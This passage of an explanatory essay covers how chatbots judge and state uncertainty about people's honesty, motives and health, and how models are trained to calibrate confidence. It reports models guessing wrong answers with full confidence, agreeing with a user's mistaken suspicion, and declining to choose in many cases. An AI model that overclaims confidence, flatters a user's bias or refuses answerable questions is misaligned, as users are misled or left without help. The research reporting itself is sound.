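The models' instructions drew on seven theories of deception. When instructed to assume that people are usually honest, the models called 88% of statements true, but when instructed to look for checkable details, they called only 32% true. Accuracy stayed between 51% and 59% under every theory. A user who tells a chatbot what signs of lying to look for may therefore get more accusations without getting more accurate ones.

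The overall averages imply that the models labeled about 46% of the lies and 37% of the true statements as lies. A verdict of "lie" therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.25. The table shows how little such a verdict should change someone's mind. The last column shows the effect of a verdict from a program that is right 74.4% of the time about both lies and truths.

| Probability of a lie before the verdict | After "lie" from the four models | After "lie" from the 74.4% program |
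|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 24% |
| 20% | 24% | 42% |
| 50% | 56% | 74% |

None of the four models is among the strongest available today. Stronger models may do better, but the text may contain too little evidence. An earlier study, *What if Deception Cannot be Detected* (2025), found that larger models such as GPT-4o were not notably better at detecting deception than smaller ones.

### One side of the story

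Chatbots usually learn about a person from someone else's account. *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they infer motives from such accounts. AI characters acted out everyday scenes in which one character had a hidden motive, which the researchers knew. Another character then described the events to one of 12 models, which had to choose between two possible motives.

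No model identified the motive from the first message in more than 81% of cases, while the majority view of ten human readers was right in 88%. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash were almost always right when they saw the events themselves, which suggests that they erred mainly because the user's account was incomplete or slanted.

In one case, a user described a new colleague, Caleb, who praised her work and wanted to learn from her. Caleb's motive was sincere, but the user suspected him of wanting her job. Grok 4.5 agreed with her and called his behaviour "a classic ingratiation tactic". When users leaned towards the wrong motive, scores fell by 7 to 12.5 points for the eight models that seldom declined to answer, and by 3.6 points for the human readers.

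Real life is harder than this test. The researchers deliberately made the motives clear, and the models had only two to choose from.

### "Is my partner lying to me?"

Nina, an invented user, shows a chatbot two messages from her partner, Daniel. At 6:10 pm he wrote, "Stuck at work, home by 8." At 9:40 he wrote, "Sorry, phone died. Leaving now." Nina adds that the messaging app showed him online at 8:30, and asks whether he is lying.

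| What the evidence shows | What could explain it | What no reader could know |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel was later than he had said. | Work took longer, or he went somewhere else. | Where he was |
| The app showed him online at 8:30, and he later wrote that his phone had died. | The phone died after 8:30, he was logged in on a computer, or he made up the excuse. | Whether his phone died, and when |
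| He gave no further explanation. | He was in a hurry, or he was hiding something, such as a surprise or an affair. | What he wanted Nina to believe |

The messages don't contradict each other. If the phone died at 8:45, everything Daniel wrote could be true. Even if he made up the excuse, we wouldn't know why.

If Nina keeps asking, the chatbot may sound more certain even though it has no new information. *Reading Too Much Into It* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 604 ambiguous social situations, asking about each one four times. In the last request, the user said she needed a clear answer. The share of explanations that the models presented as likely rose from 2% in the first reply to 34% in the last. Most of the other explanations in the last reply were still presented only as "possible".

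This rise came partly from the change in questions, from a request for a list of explanations to requests for the model's opinion. But the models' answers also expressed more certainty when the final request followed the earlier conversation than when it was sent alone.

### A rough range or a list of explanations?

The chatbot could tell Nina that the chance Daniel is lying is "between 10% and 40%". This has some advantages over a list of explanations, because she can't tell from a list whether an affair is a remote possibility or the most likely one, and she may give every item equal weight. Excessive caution is also a problem. In Taubenfeld's test, four models declined to choose in more than a third of cases, and each was right in at most half of all cases.

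But the chatbot has no good source for the 10% or the 40%. It has no records of what happened when other people sent messages like Daniel's, and Nina will probably never report back. The range could be an honest bet of the kind Dawid describes, but nobody could check the model's record, because private motives leave hardly any outcomes to compare it with. The range would look to Nina as if it came from data, and she couldn't tell that it was a guess.

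A high number might not persuade her either. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people rated whether statements were true after seeing a fictitious AI's verdict. The more confident the verdict that someone had lied, the further people's ratings were from it. This is partly because ratings can be further from a verdict near the end of the scale than from one near the middle.

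A number for intent is easier to defend when someone has recorded the outcomes. A bank may know that 90 of the last 100 messages with a certain wording and link came from fraudsters (an invented figure). A chatbot with access to that record could give the number to a customer who receives the same message. For Nina, a short list of explanations is more honest, as long as it includes innocent ones and suggests a way to find out more:

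"I can't tell from these two messages whether Daniel is lying or, if he is, why. His phone may have died after 8:30, he may have been online on a computer, or he may have made up an excuse. You could tell him that you saw him online and ask what happened."

If Nina asks again without adding anything new, the chatbot should give her the same answer.

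## Does an AI's stated uncertainty change what users do?

A chatbot that tells Nina "I can't tell" helps her only if she takes that seriously. Researchers have studied this by showing people AI answers with and without hedges and recording whether they accept the answers. Hedges usually make people more careful, but the effect can be very small and is not always an improvement.

### "I'm not sure, but"

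Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. Everyone could search the web. One group had no AI, and the other three saw a Microsoft search chatbot's answers, of which four were right and four were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

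| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with impersonal hedges | AI with first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |

Only the first-person hedges had statistically significant effects compared with no hedges. That doesn't prove they work better than impersonal ones, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, though they did differ in their willingness to use the AI. One person who read first-person hedges complained that the AI was "very non-committal in its answers".

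The wording also influenced where people thought the uncertainty came from. About 21% of those who saw first-person wording, such as "I'm not sure", blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear". The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. The wording may therefore affect whether users doubt the chatbot or the evidence, so a chatbot should choose the wording that matches the actual source of its uncertainty.

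The AI in this experiment was wrong half the time, so doubting it helped more than it usually would. When the AI was wrong, an impersonal hedge raised the share of people who answered correctly from 32.8% to 48.0%. When it was right, the hedge lowered that share from 94.8% to 83.1%. At those rates, adding impersonal hedges at random would help only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, they would lower people's accuracy by about 9 points, and first-person hedges would lower it by about 2. People might react differently to an AI they knew to be reliable, but an accurate model still needs to hedge the answers that are most likely to be wrong.

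### Two ways to fail

Users may ignore an AI's hedges and accept wrong answers, or the AI may hedge so often that users stop trusting it and reject good answers too. Researchers cannot distinguish these problems from sensible caution by measuring only how often users agree with the AI overall.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly. It hedges 25 answers, of which 15 are wrong and 10 are right.

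| User | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the hedges | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Rejects the hedged answers | 75 | 5 | 10 |
| Distrusts the chatbot and rejects 25 answers at random | 75 | 15 | 20 |

The last two users accept the same number of answers, but only one of them benefits from the hedges. To tell them apart, researchers have to analyze right and wrong answers separately and compare hedged answers with unhedged ones.

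Kim and colleagues did both. In the first-person group, people agreed with 79.5% of the unhedged answers, about the same as the 80.9% agreement in the group that saw no hedges. Hedging half of the answers therefore did not make people suspicious of the rest. But participants answered only eight questions, and their lower willingness to use the AI suggests that the harm from overhedging may come later, when people stop asking it questions. A direct test would vary the share of hedged answers between users over many sessions, which none of the experiments described here did.

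### When people barely react

A much larger experiment found a weaker effect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about houseplant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence in the answer itself.

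People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on a five-point scale and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The gap did not depend significantly on how the chatbot showed its confidence. So even 30% confidence did little to lower people's ratings, although the wrong medical answer recommended five times the correct starting dose.

This result is compatible with the earlier one because the experiments measured different things. Kim's participants had to commit to an answer and could look for a better one, while Warren's only gave their opinion of a screenshot. Kim's hedges also replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer, where they were hard to miss.

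People may also react weakly because they don't know what a confidence figure means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users before the experiment. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, some as the share of the answer that was correct, and others as the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Someone who asks about a diagnosis could also mistake the figure for the probability of having the condition.

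### Hedges in other languages

In a trivia experiment reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The published rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

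These reactions vary by language. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese. Participants read hard geography questions in English and in the other language, along with the opening words of an AI's answer. They then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves.

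| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on answers that expressed strong certainty | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's error rate when it expressed strong certainty | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated chance of relying on a wrong answer | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The last row is the product of the first two rows, which assumes that people are equally likely to rely on right and wrong answers. It covers only answers that express strong certainty. GPT-4o gave fewer of these in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases were hedges, so the overall risk in Japanese may be lower than the table suggests.

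People relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues suggest that readers discount hedges in Japanese because they are so common. If so, constant hedging could teach people to ignore hedges rather than distrust the model. However, people also relied more on confident answers in Japanese, so they may have been more willing to rely on the AI in that language whether or not it hedged.

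### Long answers sound surer

People judge an AI's confidence by more than the uncertainty it states. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the chance that an answer from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

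The researchers compared how well the models' internal confidence and people who read the models' ordinary explanations could separate right answers from wrong ones. They used the same measure that Tao and colleagues applied to hedges, on which guessing scores 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, while the people scored 59% to 60%. The internal confidence contained useful information about the models' reliability that their explanations did not convey.

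The researchers then had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation. People's estimates rose with the confidence expressed in these phrases, but they also rose with length, even though longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that follows "I'm not sure" with three paragraphs of physiology may therefore weaken the warning.

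To test well-placed hedges, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yet they did no better when they had to answer multiple-choice questions themselves, because they knew which of the model's answers to doubt but didn't know enough to correct them. Kim's participants could search the web, which may be why hedges improved their answers. A hedge is more useful if it comes with a way to find out more, such as Marta's second blood test.

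### More detail, less checking

Newer displays can show how uncertain a model is about each part of its answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three of these displays on 192 people. The medical questions were like Kim's, and the AI was again wrong half the time.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked on a source | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
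|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| One percentage for the whole answer | 66% | no significant change | no significant change | 62% |
| A diagram with a percentage for each reasoning step | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Shading on uncertain words | 73% | no significant change | no significant change | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed people's accuracy. The diagram made them check less, perhaps because studying it felt like checking, and the shading made them agree with the AI more often. The model generated the percentages itself, and models often assign high probabilities to wrong answers. Better estimates might have helped, but the experiment shows that displaying uncertainty can reduce checking.

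Some research favours expressing moderate uncertainty. Rathi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu, Song and Lee in which people trusted an AI more when it expressed medium uncertainty. Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, conclude that moderate uncertainty communication best supports appropriate reliance. But a model that is nearly certain of one answer and guessing at another should not sound moderately unsure of both, because that would mislead people about each, even if they liked the tone.

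### The same probability from an AI and an expert

People may also value a probability differently depending on who states it. In Nakamura and Kimura (2026), *How can AI probabilities be informative?*, 222 university students in Japan rated 23 statements, in words or numbers, of the probability that a stock price would rise. The statements came from either an AI or a human expert, and in both cases students found extreme probabilities more informative than moderate ones.

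Nakamura and Kimura explain the ratings with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a stated probability p is from the probability q that the listener had in mind before:

D = p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If Marta assumed her chance of disease was 50%, hearing "58%" would give her only about 0.02 bits of information. If she knew that 12% of women with her symptoms have the disease, hearing "58%" would give her about 0.87 bits. A moderate probability can therefore seem uninformative to someone who doesn't know the base rate, which is another reason to state the base rate first.

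The students' ratings fitted a model in which they gave this information less weight when it came from an AI. They also seemed to start from a lower probability of a rise. Nakamura and Kimura interpret this as a more conservative attitude to AI. But the two differences partly cancel out when the AI predicts a rise, because a likely rise is more surprising to someone who expected a fall. The students only rated the statements, so we don't know whether they would have acted differently on an AI's forecast.

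### Doubting the AI or doubting the outcome

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers, such as the capital of a country or the right dose of a drug. They tested how people react to an AI's confidence in its answer, not to the probability of an event. Looking up a capital settles the question, but Marta could confirm that the chatbot's 58% is correct and still not know whether she is ill.

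People may mistake a hard-to-predict outcome for a poor model and trust the model less. In *Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025), 240 people predicted health insurance costs with the help of an AI. Their trust fell when the AI reported high uncertainty, whether aleatoric (from chance variation in the costs) or epistemic (from gaps in the model's knowledge). Aleatoric uncertainty had the stronger effect, although it doesn't reflect a flaw in the AI. If Marta reacts the same way, she may dismiss an accurate 58% and prefer a chatbot that tells her she is ill.

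A few studies come closer to her situation. In the lie-detection experiment by Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, people resisted an AI's confident accusations. But they were judging strangers' statements, and the experiment did not compare different wordings of the same probability. The trial of the symptom checker Ada involved probabilities of illness but could not isolate their effect.

None of the experiments described here had an AI give people a probability about themselves while varying only the wording. In such a test, the AI could tell every participant that their chance of having a disease is 58%, but vary how sure it sounds of that figure. Researchers should ask participants both what they think their chance is and what they would do next, because people who repeat the 58% correctly may still reason as if they certainly have the disease, an error called belief digitization.

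## How are models trained to state uncertainty, and does the training fit judgments about people?

In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to maths questions, using its actual accuracy as the target. Their paper, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, was an early demonstration that a model can learn which probability to state.

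Most methods since then have also trained models to state answer confidence. Marta's chatbot needs to state an event probability as well, and a model can state one well and the other badly.

### Why models guess

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model answers many questions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more common. In the simplest version, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.

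Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. Guessing gets an average reward of 0.2 and "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing is always the better strategy. The model can also call its guess certain without lowering its reward, because the reward doesn't depend on stated confidence.

The same reward pushes a model towards a single answer. If answer A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, a model that always picks A gets an average reward of 0.70. One that picks A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time gets only 0.58. *SanSi* (2026) says such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability". *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that a model trained this way will be overconfident.

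Leading models in late 2026 differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know, as a share of the questions it didn't get right. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier set of questions, the rate was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor.

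A low rate does not prove that a model states good probabilities, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

### A reward for the right number

To make the stated confidence matter, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty to the usual reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns:

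reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Meteorologists have long used it to grade forecasts. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability.

Suppose the model's answer is right 70% of the time.

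| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

If p is the true chance that an answer is right and q is the chance the model states, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, this is highest when q = p, so the reward favors stating the true chance. The reward is then p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so it also favors choosing the best answer.

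If the penalty were the whole reward, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Under some other proper scoring rules, a model can still score higher this way even when a right answer earns 1. With the logarithmic score, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and is given with 50% confidence earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty can never exceed 1.

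Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that each require several pieces of information. They removed some of the necessary passages so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

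| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The model in the second row was right 63% of the time with an error of 37 points, as we would expect if it stated nearly 100% confidence every time. Asking that model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a number reduced the error only to 34 points, so most of the improvement in the last row came from the reward.

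The remaining error of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is large. If Marta's chatbot had learned to state its confidence from trivia questions, the true probability could easily be 60% when it says "80%" about her thyroid.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, had similar success with a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This is the RLCR reward with the square expanded, so their results independently support the same method. Training reduced calibration error from 38 points to 5 with no loss of accuracy. Strongly overconfident answers made up 89% of the model's errors before training and 4% afterwards.

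They also trained a model to insert a warning marker into its reasoning when it was unsure. The reward for a right answer was 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and the reward for a wrong answer was −2 without it and 0 with it. The marker therefore raises the model's expected reward when its chance of being right is below about 57%. Developers could define a word such as "probably" in the same way, by choosing rewards so that using the word gives the highest expected reward only within a certain range of probabilities.

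### Problems with the reward

A model must sometimes state a confidence of 40% during training to learn that doing so is rewarded. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers before this kind of training. They also proved that the training's push towards any confidence value weakens in proportion to how rarely the model states that value.

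RLCR left one model's confidence bunched at a few high values. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A model can reduce its average error by shifting from one commonly used confidence value to another, without getting better at identifying which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

To fix this, the researchers train the model on examples before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each question 50 times, and they give each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and either 100% if the answer is right or 0% if it is wrong. If the model succeeds 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong answers 30%, so the average target across all 50 answers is still 60%. The researchers then select equal numbers of examples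 for every target value, so that the training covers the whole scale. The model learns to state low confidence in its wrong answers but does not learn to imitate the reasoning behind them.

With this preparation, RLCR's calibration error fell from 14 points to 9 on maths and from 31 to 18 on other subjects. The error also fell when the model could use only "low", "medium" or "high", but on maths it was 16 points, because three words can't express probabilities as precisely as a percentage.

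RLCR can also make models less accurate. In *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 59.5% of maths questions correctly after ordinary training and 52.1% after RLCR. Lee and Lee had the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. When the answer was right, they penalized any gap between the two confidence levels. When it was wrong, they penalized confidence in the reasoning. Accuracy recovered to 56.7%, and calibration error on unfamiliar subjects fell from 28 points to 19.

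These extra penalties weaken the guarantee that a model scores highest by stating its confidence honestly. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and an answer is right 80% of the time, the model scores highest by stating about 69%. Such understatement may do little harm while models are overconfident, but it could make a well-calibrated model too cautious.

Another difficulty is that web search can make a chatbot more confident in its wrong answers. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model's confidence in its wrong answers with and without tools. On HotpotQA, this confidence averaged 86% without tools and 97% after training with web search. On a set of maths problems, it fell from 97% to 89% after training with a tool that runs code. Xuan and colleagues suggest that code gives the model definite feedback about its mistakes, while search results are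 noisy and can make a wrong answer look well supported. A chatbot that has just read five web pages about Marta's symptoms may therefore need more correction for overconfidence than one that has read none.

RLCR gives an answer stated with 0% confidence a reward of 0, whether the answer is right or wrong. A revised version of the reward gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. Training that included this change reduced calibration error by up to 68%.

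Another problem, which matters for diagnoses, is that on unfamiliar questions Damani's model often gave mutually exclusive answers confidences that added up to more than 100%. For a man with chest discomfort, such a model might assign 60% confidence to acid reflux in one attempt and 60% to a strained muscle in another. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on RLCR to train models to reason about a distribution of answers, which is closer to what a list of possible diagnoses requires.

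### Training a model to report its own consistency

All these rewards require someone to know the right answer, but other methods need only the model's own answers. They train the model to sound sure when it answers a question the same way nearly every time, and to hedge when its answers vary.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, call their version Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They had models answer each of 5,654 factual questions ten times and counted how many of the other answers were compatible with each one. They then added a phrase to each answer to reflect that level of agreement, such as "possible" for 40% to 55%, "likely" for 55% to 70% and "certain" for more than 90%, and trained the models on the rewritten answers.

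They scored how well the hedges matched the models' consistency on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no relationship. The largest model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78, while its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Simply asking it to express uncertainty gave a score of only 0.58.

This method teaches a model to describe how consistently it gives an answer, without making the answer more accurate. If the model has learned a false fact and repeats it ten times out of ten, the correct label under this method is "certain". *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that some methods bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy but make its wording a worse guide to its consistency.

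The mismatch is worse for a claim about a person. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 58% of women like Marta have the disease, and she asks it for a yes-or-no answer. "Yes" is more likely to be correct, so the model may give that answer every time. Its answers are then 100% consistent, and Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would train it to tell her that she certainly has the disease.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and take a model's inconsistency for a low event probability. When asked who had directed a film, one of Eikema's trained models named a man and added that it was "unlikely" he had directed it. The word meant that the model rarely gave this answer. If a chatbot named thyroid disease in three of ten attempts and told Marta it was "unlikely" that she had it, she would reasonably think she probably didn't. But the model's answers might vary because the question was vague,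 even if most women with her test result had the disease.

Another method, *SAGE* (Shi, Zhang and Ye, 2026), measures how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. Earlier measures compared the meanings of whole responses and could treat "52" and "53" as nearly the same answer. SAGE also checks whether the final answers agree, and uses the result to train the model only on the words that express uncertainty. On a trivia test, calibration error was 3 points after this training, compared with 55 when the untrained model stated its uncertainty.

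SAGE's measure is an entropy, though, not the probability of being wrong. If six of ten responses say thyroid disease and four say anaemia, and we treat the two diagnoses as completely different, the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.29, compared with 0.30 for an even split. A patient who read "29% uncertain" would probably think the chatbot was 71% sure, when its answers were close to evenly divided.

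Consistency between repeated answers would be more useful if those answers were probability estimates. If a model put Marta's chance at 57%, 58% and 60% on three attempts, there would be some reason to call its estimate stable, but not if it gave 20%, 58% and 85%. The measure would have to allow for small differences, because SAGE's rule for numbers counts 57% and 58% as different answers. Even a stable estimate can be wrong if the model uses the same mistaken base rate each time.

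### Training for the listener

The methods so far evaluate the model's statements. Since the same word, such as "probably" or "possible," can mean different things to different people, a developer could instead evaluate what listeners conclude from those statements.

Band and colleagues (2024) train a model for linguistic calibration by having readers use its text to forecast the answers to related questions. The model earns a higher reward when those forecasts are more accurate. Suppose a chatbot writes that Marta "probably" has the disease, when 58% of women like her do. A reader who takes "probably" to mean 72% has an average squared error 0.02 higher than one who reads "58 of 100". The model therefore earns a higher reward for writing "58 of 100", and no one has to define "probably".

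Developers should score each reader's forecast, not only the average. Suppose a risk is 30%, and half of the readers take "possible" to mean 10% while the other half take it to mean 50%. Their average forecast is perfect, but every reader is wrong by 20 points. Scoring the forecasts individually would penalize the use of "possible" for those errors.

LACIE, a method from Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), uses a simulated listener who judges from the model's wording whether to accept an answer. The model scores well when the listener accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. This suits a trivia question, which the listener can look up if she isn't convinced. It works less well for Marta, because accepting or rejecting "you have thyroid disease" would mean treating a probability as a yes or no, which she should avoid.

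Training takes far more judgments than people can easily supply, so developers use language models as imperfect substitutes for human listeners. Liu and colleagues tried several models and sets of instructions for rating how decisive a sentence sounds. The best combination's ratings had a correlation of about 0.67 with people's ratings, compared with 0.21 for an earlier set of instructions.

A simulated reader may also reason better than the person it represents. Recent models combine base rates and test results almost perfectly, while many people told of a 65% and a 35% possibility ignore the smaller one when they make a prediction. If the simulated reader considers both possibilities, the model being trained gets full reward for a sentence that would mislead Marta. Training might even favour statements too compact for a tired patient to understand, because another model can still interpret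 them.

### Does answer confidence become event probability?

A model's confidence in its answer is sometimes also its estimate of an event's probability. If Marta asks a chatbot whether she has a disease and it answers "yes" with 58% confidence, the answer is right only if she has the disease, so 58% is also the chatbot's estimate of the probability that she has it. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) could therefore teach a model to estimate event probabilities if developers trained it on many questions about real people and checked its answers against what happened.

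The trivia and maths questions in these experiments each have one right answer, and a better model would be more confident of it. Marta's symptoms and first test leave her diagnosis open, so a better model would not necessarily be more confident about her. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) points out that tests with a single correct label for each question can't show whether a model gives sound risk estimates, and that a model can answer such questions well while its risk estimates are badly calibrated. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not separate what the model doesn't know from what is still undetermined.

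*Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to Marta's case. It trains a model to diagnose patients and rewards its confidence with a logarithmic score that depends on whether the diagnosis was right. But this trains only the model's confidence in the diagnosis it chose, and a patient who hears "reflux, 35%" also needs to know how the other 65% is divided among other diagnoses.

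Before it can score anything, a developer needs outcomes, and these are often hard to get:

| Question | What would settle it | When a developer could learn the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Does Marta have thyroid disease? | A second blood test | Within weeks, if she takes the test and the result reaches the developer |
| Will Mr. Jones be violent within six months of discharge? | Arrest and hospital records | After six months, if the hospital discharges him and someone records any violence |
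| Did a machine write Owen's essay? | His drafts or an admission | Sometimes |
| Did Daniel mean to deceive Nina? | Daniel's honest account | Probably never |

Even when outcome data exist, the part of a system that writes to people may not learn from them. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its reward is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, with no reward before then. Only the part that estimates the value of each treatment learns from this reward. The parts that propose and explain treatments learn from examples based on clinicians' recorded decisions, so their training never compares the explanations with what happened to patients.

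Decisions also prevent some outcomes from being observed. In an example from *Narrow Decision Models*, sending a message to one department shows whether that department was the right one, but not which other department would have been. If a hospital keeps Mr. Jones because a model rated him dangerous, nobody learns whether he would have hurt anyone if released. A model trained only on discharged patients learns from people someone had already judged safe enough to release.

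A model also learns very little from a single outcome. Suppose 58% of women like Marta have the disease, and compare a model that tells them 58% with one that tells them 50%. The first has a better average Brier score, but only by 0.0064, and chance differences between patients are much larger. The average advantage would reach twice its standard error only after about 600 patients. Asking the model about Marta repeatedly, as one can with a trivia question, doesn't help, because her illness still adds only one outcome to the record.

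Some techniques that help with trivia could do harm when models judge people. Wang and colleagues recommend preparing a model with equal numbers of examples for every target confidence. If a model always answers "yes" for women like Marta, its target confidence is 100% for the 58 in 100 who are ill and 0% for the 42 who are not. Training on equal numbers of each would teach it to state 50% instead of 58%. For a disease that affects 1% of the people screened, the same balancing would make the base rate look like 50%. Later training on unbalanced cases might correct this, but developers would have to check.

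### A dataset and reward for claims about people

A suitable dataset would include real people in the proportions in which they ask for help, including those who turned out to be healthy. Each case would contain only what was known when the person asked, preferably in their own words, because patients leave out details that doctors record. The dataset would also define the event and the period, such as a violent act within six months, and researchers would follow everyone for that long, whatever the model had predicted. Researchers could learn about people who would not normally get a second test by offering it to a random sample of them.

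The reward should score the event probability and the answer confidence separately. For the event probability, the developer can use the Brier score:

score = −(stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if Marta has the disease and 0 if she does not. The chatbot's confidence in its estimate needs a different check. If the chatbot gives 90% confidence that between 50% and 65% of women like her have the disease, the developer can compare that range with the rate in a large set of records kept out of training. About nine in ten such ranges should contain the recorded rate, apart from sampling error. The model could then learn to state high confidence in a 58% figure without learning to state high confidence that Marta is ill.

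To train the wording, developers would also need to score what real listeners conclude, at least for a sample of answers. Asking listeners to repeat the probability is not enough, because they can repeat it correctly and still misuse it. On the invented figures used earlier, a 60% chance of disease gives Marta a 52% chance of a long absence from work. A listener who reports the 60% correctly but then treats the disease as certain will put the chance of a long absence at 80%. The wording would score perfectly on the repeated 60%, but the mistaken forecast would add 0.08 to the average squared error, enough for training to favour a wording that prevents the mistake. Developers could use these responses to build simulated listeners that round probabilities as people do, then compare their answers with those of new human listeners before relying on them.

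## When should a model give no estimate about a person?

A model has no sound figure to give Nina, because nobody records what messages like Daniel's turn out to mean. Sometimes a model has a sound figure, but people object to using it to judge one member of a group because it describes the group as a whole.

### The spectator who may not have paid

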